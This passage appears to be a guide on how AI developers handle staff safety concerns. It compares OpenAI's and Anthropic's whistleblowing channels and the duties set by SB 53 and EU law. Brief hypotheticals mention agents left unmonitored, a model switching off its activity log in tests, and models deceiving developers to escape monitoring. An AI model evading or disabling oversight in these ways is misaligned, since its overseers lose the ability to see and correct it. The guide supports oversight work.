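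> I disagree with the statement that the model is below our limit for breaking into networks. We planned 300 runs and stopped at 100 because the launch date moved. A model that succeeds in 1 per cent of attempts would have no successes in 100 runs about 37 per cent of the time, but in 300 runs only about 5 per cent of the time. I don't know whether the model is over the limit, but we haven't done enough runs to say that it is under. If we are wrong, we will be giving a hacking tool to every customer. The other 200 runs would take a week. We could delay the launch until they finish, or launch on Thursday without network access. I discussed this with my manager yesterday and he disagreed. Please reply before Wednesday's launch meeting.

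The memo disputes one sentence, admits what she does not know and offers two ways out. Her figures assume that each run is independent, which a reviewer can check. The company might handle it like this:

| Day | Who acts | What goes in the file |
|---|---|---|
| Friday | Her manager | He attaches the memo to the draft and adds his own reply |
| Monday | His manager | She meets the evaluator alone and writes down whether she agrees |
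| Tuesday | A specialist who has not worked on the model | He checks the figures and writes a page of advice |
| Wednesday | The launch committee | It hears the evaluator before deciding, and the chair signs a written reply |
| A week after launch | The chair | He adds the results of the remaining runs |

The committee cannot approve the launch until the chair has replied. Suppose he overrules her, writing that a very similar model passed all 300 runs last month and that the company monitors customers for hacking. He orders the remaining runs and promises to switch off network access the same day if any of them succeeds. He corrects the risk assessment to say that the test is incomplete.

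She may still think he is wrong, and she does not have to sign anything saying she agrees. The board receives the risk assessment with her memo and his reply attached. If 4 of the remaining 200 runs succeed, the model is over the limit, and the file shows what the committee knew and why it went ahead. Her objection was correct even if none succeeds, because 100 runs did not support the original sentence. A manager who marked her down for a false alarm would discourage her colleagues from writing similar memos.

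### When staff went public in 2026

In 2026 many AI employees took their disagreements outside their companies. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, he wrote that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". According to The Irish Times, he told an interviewer that incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in had added to his worries, but that his decision was "mostly a gradual emotional thing". He did not describe a particular warning that Anthropic had refused to hear.

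Other people spoke publicly and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that AI companies needed to slow down. Employees of several companies met in encrypted chats and at private dinners. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers hold their companies to safety commitments. Staff also signed open letters, such as "Pacing the Frontier", and some joked that they had lost count of how many.

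Their leaders agreed with much of this. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower improvement in AI capabilities, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the effort. But two people told The New York Times, in a report republished by The Irish Times, that the companies feared agreeing with each other to pause could break competition law. An employee could therefore persuade the chief executive and still not get a pause, and a better procedure for dissent inside one company would not solve that.

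David Robinson's October essay, which called OpenAI's culture broken, is more relevant to internal routes for raising concerns because he had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches. KOA's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) reports that he had worked there for three and a half years and argued that safety controls fail repeatedly across the industry. OpenAI had just delayed its GPT-6.1 Astra model because, Saachi Jain said, it did not meet the company's safety standards. The delay is compatible with Robinson's criticism, since a company may stop one launch after a series of public incidents and still give its staff too little time to find problems in the others. To judge how OpenAI handles dissent, an assessor would need to know whether Robinson objected in writing to any of those 12 launches, and what reply he got.

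The disagreement continued into November, when Axios reported a split between researchers and executives at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks*, some of the people Axios interviewed were convinced that humans could keep control of much more capable models, while others wanted to pause training. Mint's summary noted that several employees doubted that management took safety seriously. Amodei said that speed and safety do not necessarily conflict, and that Anthropic would not speed up training or release until it was confident enough in its models' safety.

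These events show that many employees were worried and that their leaders knew it. They are weaker evidence that internal routes failed, because people also resign or go to the press over disagreements that their managers heard in full. Someone whose manager ignored her may write much the same resignation letter as someone who lost a fair argument, and a board can tell them apart only if the company keeps the kind of file described above. If a safety researcher quits over a launch without having filed a dissent, the board should find out whether she knew she could file one and what she thought would happen if she did. The NRC surveys everyone who leaves, and between 2014 and early 2017, 7 per cent of those who answered said that fear of reprisal had influenced their decision to leave.

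## Setting up and running a formal reporting channel

A formal reporting channel is a way to submit a concern that someone at the company must record and respond to. Staff need one when open disagreement has failed, when they suspect misconduct, or when they are afraid to give their names.

Of the six developers that AIWI tracks, only OpenAI and Anthropic had published their rules for a formal reporting channel by January 2026. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January and still on its website in July, covers both misconduct and safety concerns. Anthropic's policy, published in December 2025 and revised in February 2026, covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anthropic promises more than OpenAI about how it will handle a report, mainly in the RSP itself, which it last revised in July.

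### Submitting a report

An OpenAI employee can report misconduct to her manager, Human Resources, Legal, the security investigators or Compliance (which checks whether the company follows the law and its own rules). She can also use the Integrity Line, a 24-hour service for anonymous reports that the company introduced in April 2024 (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI prefers that staff raise safety concerns through ordinary discussion, because judging them takes a lot of context, but staff can go to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time. OpenAI expects managers to promptly pass on concerns they hear.

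Anthropic has three channels for safety concerns: an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services, a forum for suggesting improvements, and an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of the RSP. It promises to investigate reports of a breach. Under the reporting policy, an informal conversation does not count as a report. An engineer who tells her team leader over lunch that someone skipped a required test has therefore not made a report, and she may wait weeks for an answer that nobody is required to give. A company that adopts this rule should require managers to ask, "Do you want to report this formally?" and write down the reply.

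At OpenAI, it is hard to decide whether a report is a safety concern or misconduct. The company lists failure to comply with its Preparedness Framework as an example of a safety concern, but it classes an intentional breach of a safety policy as misconduct. It investigates misconduct but gives safety concerns a lighter review. The person reporting a breach usually can't know whether it was intentional, and often only an investigation could establish that. Compliance should treat a suspected breach as misconduct until it knows more.

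Some advisers tell staff to avoid internal channels. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) quotes a warning from the National Whistleblower Center, an American nonprofit, that company lawyers who receive a report must act in the company's interest. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) reports that in 95 per cent of the retaliation cases the US Securities and Exchange Commission documented, the person had first reported internally. Most people report internally first, and an employer can't punish a report it never hears about, so this figure is less alarming than it sounds. Still, AIWI's advice to see an independent lawyer before reporting something serious is sensible, and a company confident in its channel could offer to pay for an hour with one.

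The form can be short. It should ask what happened, how the person knows, how many others know, and who must not see the report. It should also ask for the date after which an answer would be useless, because a concern about Tuesday's launch needs an answer sooner than one about next year's hiring plan.

### How anonymous messaging works

Older hotlines often left the investigator with a message and no way to ask about it. An outside platform lets the two sides write to each other without the company learning who the reporter is. Anthropic uses a supplier called NAVEX, according to AIWI. OpenAI's Integrity Line also allows replies, and OpenAI says it has no access to metadata that could identify the sender. A typical exchange goes like this:

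1. The employee opens the platform's public page on her own phone, away from the company's network, and writes her report.
2. The platform gives her a case number and a password without asking for her name.
3. The investigator logs in separately and reads the text. He can't see her internet address.
4. He types a question. If she has left no contact details, the platform can't alert her, so she has to log in again to find it.
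5. She answers, or decides that the answer would identify her and declines. If she loses the password, she has to start a new report.

The fourth step often fails because a frightened person may send one message and never return. The first screen should show her when to come back, for example after two working days and then every Friday.

The platform can't hide the facts in a report, and those facts may point to the few people who knew them. If one of those people also objected at last week's launch meeting, the investigator can guess who sent the report. Open disagreement therefore makes anonymous reporting harder, because someone who has already put an objection in writing has little anonymity left on that subject. The report's timing, a distinctive phrase, or a record of who opened a file an hour before the report arrived can also identify the reporter. A company could also search staff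 messages to find the reporter, as OpenAI reportedly did to trace a leak.

To stay anonymous, the employee should use her own phone, but she would have to move a document there before she could attach it. OpenAI's policy lists taking documents outside the company's computer systems as misconduct, unless the law protects doing so, and states no exception for the Integrity Line. She would be safer giving the document's title, date and location so that the investigator can fetch it. He should request the same records from several projects so that his request doesn't show which project prompted it.

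When only one person knew a reported fact, she can't be anonymous, and the company should say so. She then has to rely on confidentiality. OpenAI shares reporters' names only with people who strictly need to know them. In the European Union, it also promises to get a reporter's explicit consent before revealing her name to anyone beyond authorised staff, unless the law requires disclosure. It could easily extend that promise to reporters everywhere.

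### Acknowledging the report and checking for conflicts

OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within 2 business days and, barring unusual circumstances, gives an update within 30 days of receiving it. The AI Whistleblower Initiative welcomed these deadlines as an answer to its complaint that people who reported might hear nothing. However, the deadlines appear only in the policy's section on misconduct. For a safety concern, OpenAI promises to tell the person who raised it once the review has ended, but sets no deadline. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company to investigate "promptly" and also sets no deadline.

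The deadline for the first update on a safety report would be better if it depended on the decision in dispute. Thirty days is reasonable for an accusation of fraud, but a developer can train, test and release a model in that time. If an employee writes on Thursday evening about a launch on Tuesday, someone who understands the subject needs to read her report on Friday, rather than just acknowledge it on Monday.

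The acknowledgement of a report should include a case number, the date and the name of the person responsible. It should contain no confidential details, so that the employee can keep a copy at home. If she later claims that the company punished her for reporting, she can use the copy to prove when she reported, without having taken any confidential documents.

OpenAI confirms that there are no conflicts of interest before it assigns a case, but its policy does not specify who confirms this or what counts as a conflict. A company could write three tests into its policy: whether the investigator works for anyone named in the report, took part in the disputed decision, or has pay that depends on it. Almost everyone at an AI developer owns shares and would fail the third test if a launch affected the share price. The company has to accept this in ordinary cases, but it should hire an outside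 investigator who owns no shares for a case that could stop a major launch.

Anthropic's default arrangement creates a conflict of interest because the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who receives the reports, also approves launches and interprets the Responsible Scaling Policy. Suppose an employee reports that a launch went ahead without a required risk analysis. If the RSO approved the launch because he read the requirement differently, he would be judging a complaint about his own reading, even though the report never mentions him.

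### When the report is about the recipient

Anthropic has changed how it handles this problem. Under its December 2025 policy, reports went to the RSO unless they concerned his own behaviour, in which case they went to the company's president. The president, Daniela Amodei, is a co-founder and the chief executive's sister, so an employee who thought that the RSO and the chief executive had together ignored a danger might reasonably have hesitated to write to her.

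Since the February 2026 revision, the person reporting has been able to choose among named leaders. The RSP requires the options to include the RSO and at least one executive who does not report to him. If the report concerns the RSO's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. Letting the employee choose is an improvement, mainly because she knows things about the people involved that no written rule could anticipate. She may know that two executives are close friends, or that one of them pushed for the launch.

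The rule still has two gaps. Amodei sits on the board, so a report to her could satisfy the requirement for a board member without reaching any independent director. The requirement also covers only reports about the RSO. If a report is about the chief executive, the RSP guarantees only that it will go to an executive outside the RSO's team, who probably works for the chief executive.

OpenAI's policy has no separate route for reports about senior leaders. Compliance decides whether to tell the board's Audit Committee about a serious allegation of misconduct, and whether to take a safety concern to the Safety and Security Committee. The policy does not specify whom Compliance itself answers to. If an employee reports the chief executive through the Integrity Line, people who work for him will read the report first. They may handle it well, but the employee cannot know that in advance. AIWI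 lists a separate route among the requirements of California's frontier AI law that OpenAI does not explicitly commit to meeting in its policy.

The most reliable solution is to have the platform route reports automatically. The form asks whether the report concerns the chief executive, the head of safety, the chief lawyer or anyone in Compliance. If the employee ticks yes, the report goes directly to an independent director and an outside law firm, and no employee receives a copy. The company should test this twice a year with a dummy report, because directors change and a report sent to an old address can go unread for months.

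### Investigating and deciding

OpenAI normally assigns misconduct cases to Compliance, Employee Relations, Security or the lawyers who work with Security. The investigator collects documents, interviews the people involved and tries to determine whether anyone broke the law or a company policy. The investigation may stop if the report is too vague. In technical cases, the investigator should start by copying the logs and old drafts, because people may learn of the investigation once interviews begin.

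The investigator then discusses his findings with people such as HR and reports to "the appropriate manager for alignment on outcome and any disciplinary action." It is unclear whether the manager can change the finding or only decide the punishment. A company should have the investigator sign and file his finding before the manager sees it, so that the manager can choose a mild penalty but can't change the finding.

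OpenAI handles safety concerns differently. Its compliance team works with subject experts to check whether the right people are making, or have made, the decision with enough information. The team may conclude that the decision meets this standard, or take the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation.

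One good argument for this approach is that many safety disputes involve no wrongdoing, and colleagues will talk more freely to a reviewer who isn't looking for someone to blame. Another is that compliance staff are poorly placed to overrule specialists on whether a model is dangerous. But the reviewer can find that everything was in order even if the decision was wrong, as long as a suitable person made it knowing the facts. OpenAI also keeps safety concerns out of its investigation procedure, so they don't get that procedure's deadlines, explicit fact-finding stage or later check on the person who reported. OpenAI could promise all three for safety concerns without accusing anyone.

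The choice of experts matters because the person who best understands a strange test result may well have designed the test. Compliance should hear from that person as a witness and get its advice from someone on another team. AIWI notes that OpenAI does not specify whether these experts come from inside or outside the company.

Anthropic promises more at this stage, committing to investigate every report of a breach, correct any breach it confirms, and document the report and the findings. The board gets quarterly updates on reports, including unsubstantiated ones, so a director can question a case that an executive dismissed. If a confirmed breach involves a material safety risk, Anthropic will tell the board promptly and may tell the public. A low number of reports can reflect either few breaches or little trust in the channel.

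Anthropic investigates only whether someone broke its Responsible Scaling Policy, which leaves a lot to judgement, so a tester might show that a safeguard works badly and still have no breach to report. OpenAI would accept her concern, because its examples of reportable concerns include inadequate safeguards, weak monitoring and new risks from a model's capabilities.

### Replying, appealing and checking back

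Under its policy, OpenAI tells people who report misconduct as much about the outcome as privacy and the law allow. For safety concerns, it warns that not everyone will be completely satisfied, because people can disagree in good faith. It also asks staff who dislike a decision to consider whether colleagues made it with good intent, sound reasoning and real debate. That is fair advice, but someone who already expects that raising a concern will achieve nothing could read it as a request to drop the matter.

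A useful reply to a safety concern tells the employee who made the decision, what information they had, why they decided as they did, and what evidence would change their minds. An example is "The launch committee saw your test result on 3 May. It judged the risk acceptable because the model has no network access, and it will look again if that changes." The employee can check this reply and point out a mistake, for example if the model got network access last week. She couldn't do that with a reply like "The review has concluded that appropriate stakeholders were involved."

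An employee can contest a reply only if the channel stays open after it. OpenAI's policy contains no appeal, and AIWI criticises the lack of a route to the Safety and Security Committee for people who disagree with an outcome. The RSP has no appeal either, although the quarterly updates give Anthropic's directors a chance to notice a bad decision. An AI developer could allow 5 business days for an appeal, compared with the NRC's 15, and limit it to new facts or points that the reply ignored. Someone who took no part in the first decision could hear it. These limits would keep directors from deciding every technical dispute twice.

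OpenAI may contact the employee who made a report 30 to 45 days after closing some cases to ask about support or reprisals. Its examples of such cases include retaliation and harassment but not safety concerns. The check also comes too early to catch the most common quiet punishments. If a company reviews pay and promotion twice a year, a manager who resents a report may have no chance to act on it for five months, so a second check should follow the employee's next performance review. If she reported anonymously, the investigator can leave the question on the reporting platform, but she will see it only if someone told her to look there.

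Staff will also judge a channel by what happens to people who speak up in other ways. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information, while the three called the reasons pretexts and warned of a chilling effect on former colleagues. OpenAI's policy protects good-faith reports to public authorities, but it lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. An employee who wants a second opinion from an outside research group needs to know which rule applies before she talks to anyone, and a channel could offer that advice.

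### How outsiders rate the policies

AIWI had a group of whistleblowing scholars and lawyers review OpenAI's 2024 policy, then sent the company 13 recommendations. OpenAI replaced the three-page policy with a 13-page one, and AIWI judged that the new version significantly or partly met 8 of the recommendations, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical. Those three covered a bigger role for Compliance, a separate category for safety concerns, and the deadlines. OpenAI said it had begun the revision before it received the recommendations.

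Most of the remaining gaps concern whether OpenAI's promises would protect an employee in a dispute. AIWI could not tell how independent Compliance is from executives, or whether the ban on retaliation gives employees any enforceable rights beyond those they already have by law. OpenAI also has not ruled out using legal privilege to withhold its discussions of a report, which could leave a dismissed employee without the evidence she needs. It publishes nothing about how well the system works. Anthropic has at least promised to monitor its policy and have outsiders review it, though AIWI had no details of what the monitoring and review would measure.

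AIWI, which is also a campaign group, called this assessment preliminary. After the October dismissals, its co-founder argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) that they exposed the risks of self-regulation. But readers can easily check AIWI's findings against the text of the policy, and AIWI fairly points out that OpenAI attracts detailed criticism partly because it published its policy.

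The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more companies in less depth. In the July edition, seven experts graded nine developers on evidence collected up to 3 June. Three of the four indicators under governance and accountability concern whistleblowing: whether the policy is public, how good it is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up.

| Company | Governance and accountability | Answered the institute's survey |
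|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C− | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | No |
| Z.ai | F | Yes |
| xAI | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | No |
| Mistral | F | No |

No company got an A, and only Anthropic got a B. Anthropic's lead of a full grade over OpenAI doesn't prove that it has the better channel, because the fourth indicator covers a company's structure and mandate, and each expert chose how much weight to give it. A low grade can also reflect missing information. The institute found no clear whistleblowing channel at the three Chinese companies and advised each to establish and publicise a policy. A report can only produce advice if it goes to a body that can't stop a launch without the executives' agreement, and the institute's main complaint about Google DeepMind was that nobody could tell which internal body has that power.

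The experts thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but marked the company down for suppressing dissent, including by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids someone from criticising the company. An assessor who read only the policy would have missed this. Anthropic promises in the RSP not to use such agreements in a way that could stop people from publicly raising safety concerns.

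### The same concern in both systems

Suppose a company has promised in its published safety rules that an automatic monitor checks everything its AI agents do on its own computers. An engineer discovers that one research team switched the monitor off for three weeks because it slowed down their experiments. She tells her team leader, who says he will look into it. Two weeks later she has heard nothing, so she reports the shutdown anonymously. In a real case, staff at either company might do better than their written rules require.

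At Anthropic, her talk with the team leader did not count as a report, so the case begins on Monday. She can choose who receives her report, and she picks an executive outside the Responsible Scaling Officer's team because the officer also helps to direct research. The investigator must decide whether switching off the monitoring broke the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic promises to keep to the safeguards it describes in its Risk Reports or to track and report noteworthy changes. The three weeks without monitoring look like a breach if nobody recorded them, but there may be no breach if the team noted them for the next Risk Report, even though the agents ran unmonitored for just as long. Either way, the directors should hear of her report in the next quarterly update.

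At OpenAI, the team leader should already have passed her concern on. When her report arrives, Compliance has to classify it as misconduct or as a safety concern. The researchers switched the monitor off on purpose, but they may not have known about the promise. If Compliance treats the case as misconduct, she should get an acknowledgement by Wednesday and an update within 30 days. If it treats the case as a safety concern, experts will ask who made the decision and what that person knew. If a vice-president approved the switch-off after reading a summary of the risks, the review could end there, and she would be told that it had ended. The board would hear about it only if Compliance chose to tell it.

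The engineer might instead find that the monitor stayed on but missed a fifth of the harmful actions in her tests, when the company had never promised a particular rate. Anthropic's formal channel doesn't cover this, so she would have to use the forum or argue her case in ordinary meetings. At OpenAI she could report it to the Integrity Line, anonymously if she liked, and Compliance would have to review it. She would therefore be better off at OpenAI with this concern, although Anthropic would have been better for the first one.

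A company writing its own policy doesn't have to choose between them. It could tell its staff:

> We investigate every safety concern, whether or not anyone broke a rule. Someone who understands the subject will read your report within one business day. You will get a written answer with reasons within 10 business days, or before the launch or training run you are worried about, if that is sooner. If you think the answer is wrong, you have 5 business days to appeal to the director who chairs the board's safety committee. If your report concerns the chief executive, the head of safety or anyone in Compliance, it goes to that director, and no employee sees it first.

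This would cost more than either existing system. The company would need several technically skilled reviewers who can drop other work at a day's notice, and some reports would delay a launch and then turn out to be mistaken. The director would also need a technical adviser who doesn't work for the people named in the report. Otherwise, he would have to ask those people to explain the evidence against them.

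## Meeting the legal requirements for reporting channels

A company that adopted the sample policy above could still break California law, because the policy leaves out three requirements of SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI. Large developers must accept anonymous reports, give the person who made the report monthly updates, and share reports with directors every quarter.

California protects a small group of employees who report extreme dangers, even if no law has been broken. The European Union protects almost anyone who works with a company, but only if they report a breach of EU law. A developer with staff in both places has to follow both sets of rules, and before an employee reports a concern, she needs to know which set protects her.

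### Whom and what SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They may not retaliate against covered employees or use contracts to silence them, and they must tell these employees their rights. Only large developers, whose revenue together with that of their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, must run an anonymous reporting channel.

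A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include model theft that leads to injury or property damage, loss of control that injures or kills someone, and catastrophic harm. They also include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk is materially higher.

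SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports either of two things. The first is a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute to the incident in one of a few ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. A fall in the company's share price does not count as property damage.

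The second, which may be more useful to staff, is a breach of SB 53's own rules on transparency and safety. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. If the company starts using a model before it has run the tests its framework promises, it has broken the law. An employee who reports this doesn't have to show that the model was dangerous.

A covered employee can report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. This list does not include journalists, outside researchers or foreign regulators.

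### An evaluator, a product engineer and a contractor

An evaluator who tests whether models can help make biological weapons is clearly a covered employee, because her job is to assess that risk, but one who tests for political bias probably isn't.

But SB 53 may not cover everything a covered evaluator reports. For example, the tester whose model switched off its activity log in 6 of 200 runs doesn't know why it happened, so she may struggle to show a specific danger to more than 50 people. She has a better case if she reasonably believes that the model was deceiving the company in a way that raised catastrophic risk. The company would then have had 15 days to report the incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, and if it didn't, she could report that.

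A product engineer is harder to classify. Suppose he builds the tool that lets a model control a web browser, and he notices that the filter for dangerous requests doesn't work there. He can argue that he is responsible for addressing the risk if his duties include maintaining the filter, but probably not if he only designs the buttons. The statute doesn't specify whether his job description or his actual work determines this. If he falls outside the definition, he can still use California's general whistleblower law to report a breach of SB 53, but not to report a danger that doesn't violate any law.

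A company can remove much of this doubt by opening its channel to everyone. OpenAI's policy doesn't restrict who may use the anonymous channel for these concerns, which AIWI takes to suggest that OpenAI may treat all employees as covered. Still, a court would apply the statute's definition, so access to the channel might not give the engineer the right to sue under SB 53.

Contractors are in the weakest position. An earlier version of the bill protected them, but an analysis by the California Legislature shows that they were later removed. The change excludes freelance testers and probably also people who work for outside evaluation firms, although both groups may see the same results as the developer's own staff. The developer could promise in its contracts that these workers may use the reporting channel and that it will not end their work because they used it.

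### What the channel must do

A large developer must provide a "reasonable internal process" that accepts anonymous reports from covered employees. An employee can use it if she believes in good faith that her information points to a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53, but she needs reasonable cause for that belief to be protected from retaliation. An honest but poorly supported report could therefore be accepted through this process without protecting her under this part of the law. She should write down the facts behind her belief, and the reporting form should ask for them.

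Every month until the investigation ends, the company must tell the person who reported the concern how the investigation is going and what it has done in response. If that person is anonymous, the company can do this only through a platform with two-way messaging.

The company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but a quarterly meeting may come long after the launch. Sharing the reports could also expose the reporter, because SB 53 doesn't require the company to remove details that identify her. A company should remove those details before circulating the file.

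If a report alleges wrongdoing by an officer or director, the rule on quarterly sharing doesn't apply to that person. But this exception doesn't prevent the accused executive from receiving the original report or supervising the investigation, nor does it send the case to an independent director. And if an employee reports that the chief executive made a reckless decision but doesn't accuse him of wrongdoing, the chief executive could receive the report under the ordinary rule. The automatic route to an outside director described earlier would close these gaps.

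The company can tell staff about their rights in one of two ways. It can keep a notice on display at work, give the same notice to new covered employees and periodically send it to covered employees who work remotely. Or it can send every covered employee a written notice at least once a year and make sure each one acknowledges it. With the yearly notice, it is easier to prove that employees were told, and the company could also use it to tell people whether it considers them covered.

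An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once she shows that her report probably contributed to the company's action, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. She can ask for a temporary order before the trial, for example to keep her job. The judge must consider whether refusing the order would deter her colleagues from reporting concerns. An appeal doesn't suspend the order. If she wins, the court can order the company to pay her legal fees.

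SB 53 also has a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can seek. It applies to failures such as false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of the published framework. The penalty section doesn't mention the internal channel, so a company might run a poor channel without risking this fine, unless it promised a better one in its framework.

### The EU directive and breaches of the AI Act

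The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, sets minimum standards for protecting people who report breaches of EU law. Each member state has to put these standards into its own law. In a guide to how the directive works for AI staff, Santeri Koivula of the Future of Life Institute and AIWI's founder Karl Koch write that every member state had adopted a law by July 2025, but the European Commission had not yet confirmed that all of these laws met the standards.

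The directive protects far more people than SB 53. Evaluators, product engineers, contractors, job applicants, shareholders, suppliers and former employees can all use it. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of the report. Protection may depend on where someone works and which law governs her contract. Koivula and Koch write that a person based in the EU is protected even with a foreign contract, while AIWI's guidance on reporting to the EU refers to contracts governed by EU law. Someone in Dublin with a Californian contract should ask a lawyer which view applies.

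Employers with 50 or more workers must have an internal channel run by an impartial person or department. They must acknowledge a report within seven days, follow it up and give feedback within three months. An employee can report directly to a public authority instead, or to both at once. She needs reasonable cause to believe her information is true and shows a breach. If she suffers harm after reporting, the employer must prove the report was not the reason.

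She can sometimes go to the press as well. The directive generally allows this if the company or authority fails to act in time, or if she reasonably believes the public faces an imminent danger, such as irreversible damage. National rules differ, and Koivula and Koch describe public disclosure as a last resort. Even so, an employee in Europe may have a protected way to warn the public before a launch, which SB 53 doesn't offer.

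Since 2 August 2026, the directive has explicitly protected people who report breaches of the EU's AI Act. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87* reproduces the relevant provision. An employee could report, for example, that one of the most capable models lacks adequate cybersecurity. She could also report an attempt to get round a rule's purpose while obeying its wording. But the directive doesn't protect her for reporting a danger that breaches no EU rule.

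It is also unclear whether the directive covers risks that arise only from a company's own use of a model. If it doesn't, staff who report a danger from an unreleased model could lack protection. SB 53 is clearer here because its definition of catastrophic risk covers risks from developing, storing and using a model as well as from releasing it.

### Reporting to the AI Office

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, opened its own reporting channel in November 2025. According to Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026), employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies can use it. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts anonymous reports in any EU language and has a secure inbox for follow-up questions. Reporters should check that they have opened the right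 form, because the Commission has a separate tool for complaints about AI systems. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, warns that those complaints are not anonymous.

The AI Office can act on the reports it receives, as it and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A Californian employee can report to the AI Office anonymously, but if her employer identifies her, the directive may not protect her. SB 53 wouldn't protect her for that report either, because the AI Office is not one of its permitted recipients. For people the directive does protect, Koivula and Koch expected national authorities to offer the strongest protection, because these authorities can pass a case on to the EU.

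### What the Code of Practice expects

Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale risks to the public. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers can show that they do this. The Code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive evidence that a company has obeyed the Act. The Code also does not replace the duties in the Whistleblower Directive.

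Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter promise to promote a healthy risk culture. One sign of such a culture is that staff say in anonymous surveys that they are "comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks", know about the reporting channels and are familiar with the company's safety framework. Another is that these channels "are actively used and reports are acted upon appropriately". A third is that safety staff have suitable incentives and enough independence to assess risks without bias.

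These are examples rather than separate duties, so a company can sign the Code and never run a survey. Because the example specifies the desired result, a company that does run one has less reason to ask difficult questions. An assessor should ask for the questions and response rate as well as the result. The Code also sets no threshold for "actively used", so a company that receives two reports a year could claim that its channel qualifies.

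A company can meet the Code's requirement on responsibilities by giving the monitoring of systemic risk to a senior executive who does not also run research or product development. Mia Glaese, who is in charge of both research and safety at OpenAI, wouldn't fit that description, but OpenAI could give the job to someone else or meet the requirement in another way. Under the Code, the company's leadership should also make sure that the people responsible for risk have enough staff, money, information and computing power.

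Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral have signed the whole Code, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek is on the Commission's list. Companies that didn't sign still have to obey the AI Act, but they have to prove their compliance some other way.

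### Gaps in US federal law

Federal law may not protect an American employee from retaliation if she reports a concern internally first, as her employer asks. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court decided that the ban on retaliation in the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, protects only people who have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The case concerned a vice-president who had not told the SEC about suspected breaches of securities law, and who said his company had dismissed him after he reported them to senior managers.

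The ruling gives employees a reason to contact the SEC before, or at the same time as, they contact their employer. But going to the SEC is of limited use to safety staff, because the agency deals with investors and markets. An evaluator might have a case for the SEC if the company misled investors about a model's risks, but not merely because the model is dangerous. Another federal law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, protects employees of listed companies who report internally, but mainly when they report fraud against shareholders.

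In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) illustrate the wider gap with a hypothetical case. A company finds that its new model can plan cyberattacks that would cripple critical infrastructure and cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. Under pressure from competitors, it releases the model with safeguards that employees think are easy to bypass, and it misrepresents the test results. Bullock and Arnold doubt that an employee who told the government would have any remedy if the company fired her.

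SB 53 became law after the paper was written, but it may not cover the case the paper describes. Most companies would regard an attack that caused tens of millions of dollars in damage as a disaster, but that is far below the law's $1 billion threshold. The employee would therefore have to show that the attacks could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or that the company had broken another part of the law.

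The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would fill much of this gap. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it on 15 May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect people who report that a company failed to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The danger wouldn't have to involve a breach of law or a minimum number of victims. The bill would also protect reports of security weaknesses that could let foreign countries or criminals steal a model. Companies couldn't make staff sign these rights away.

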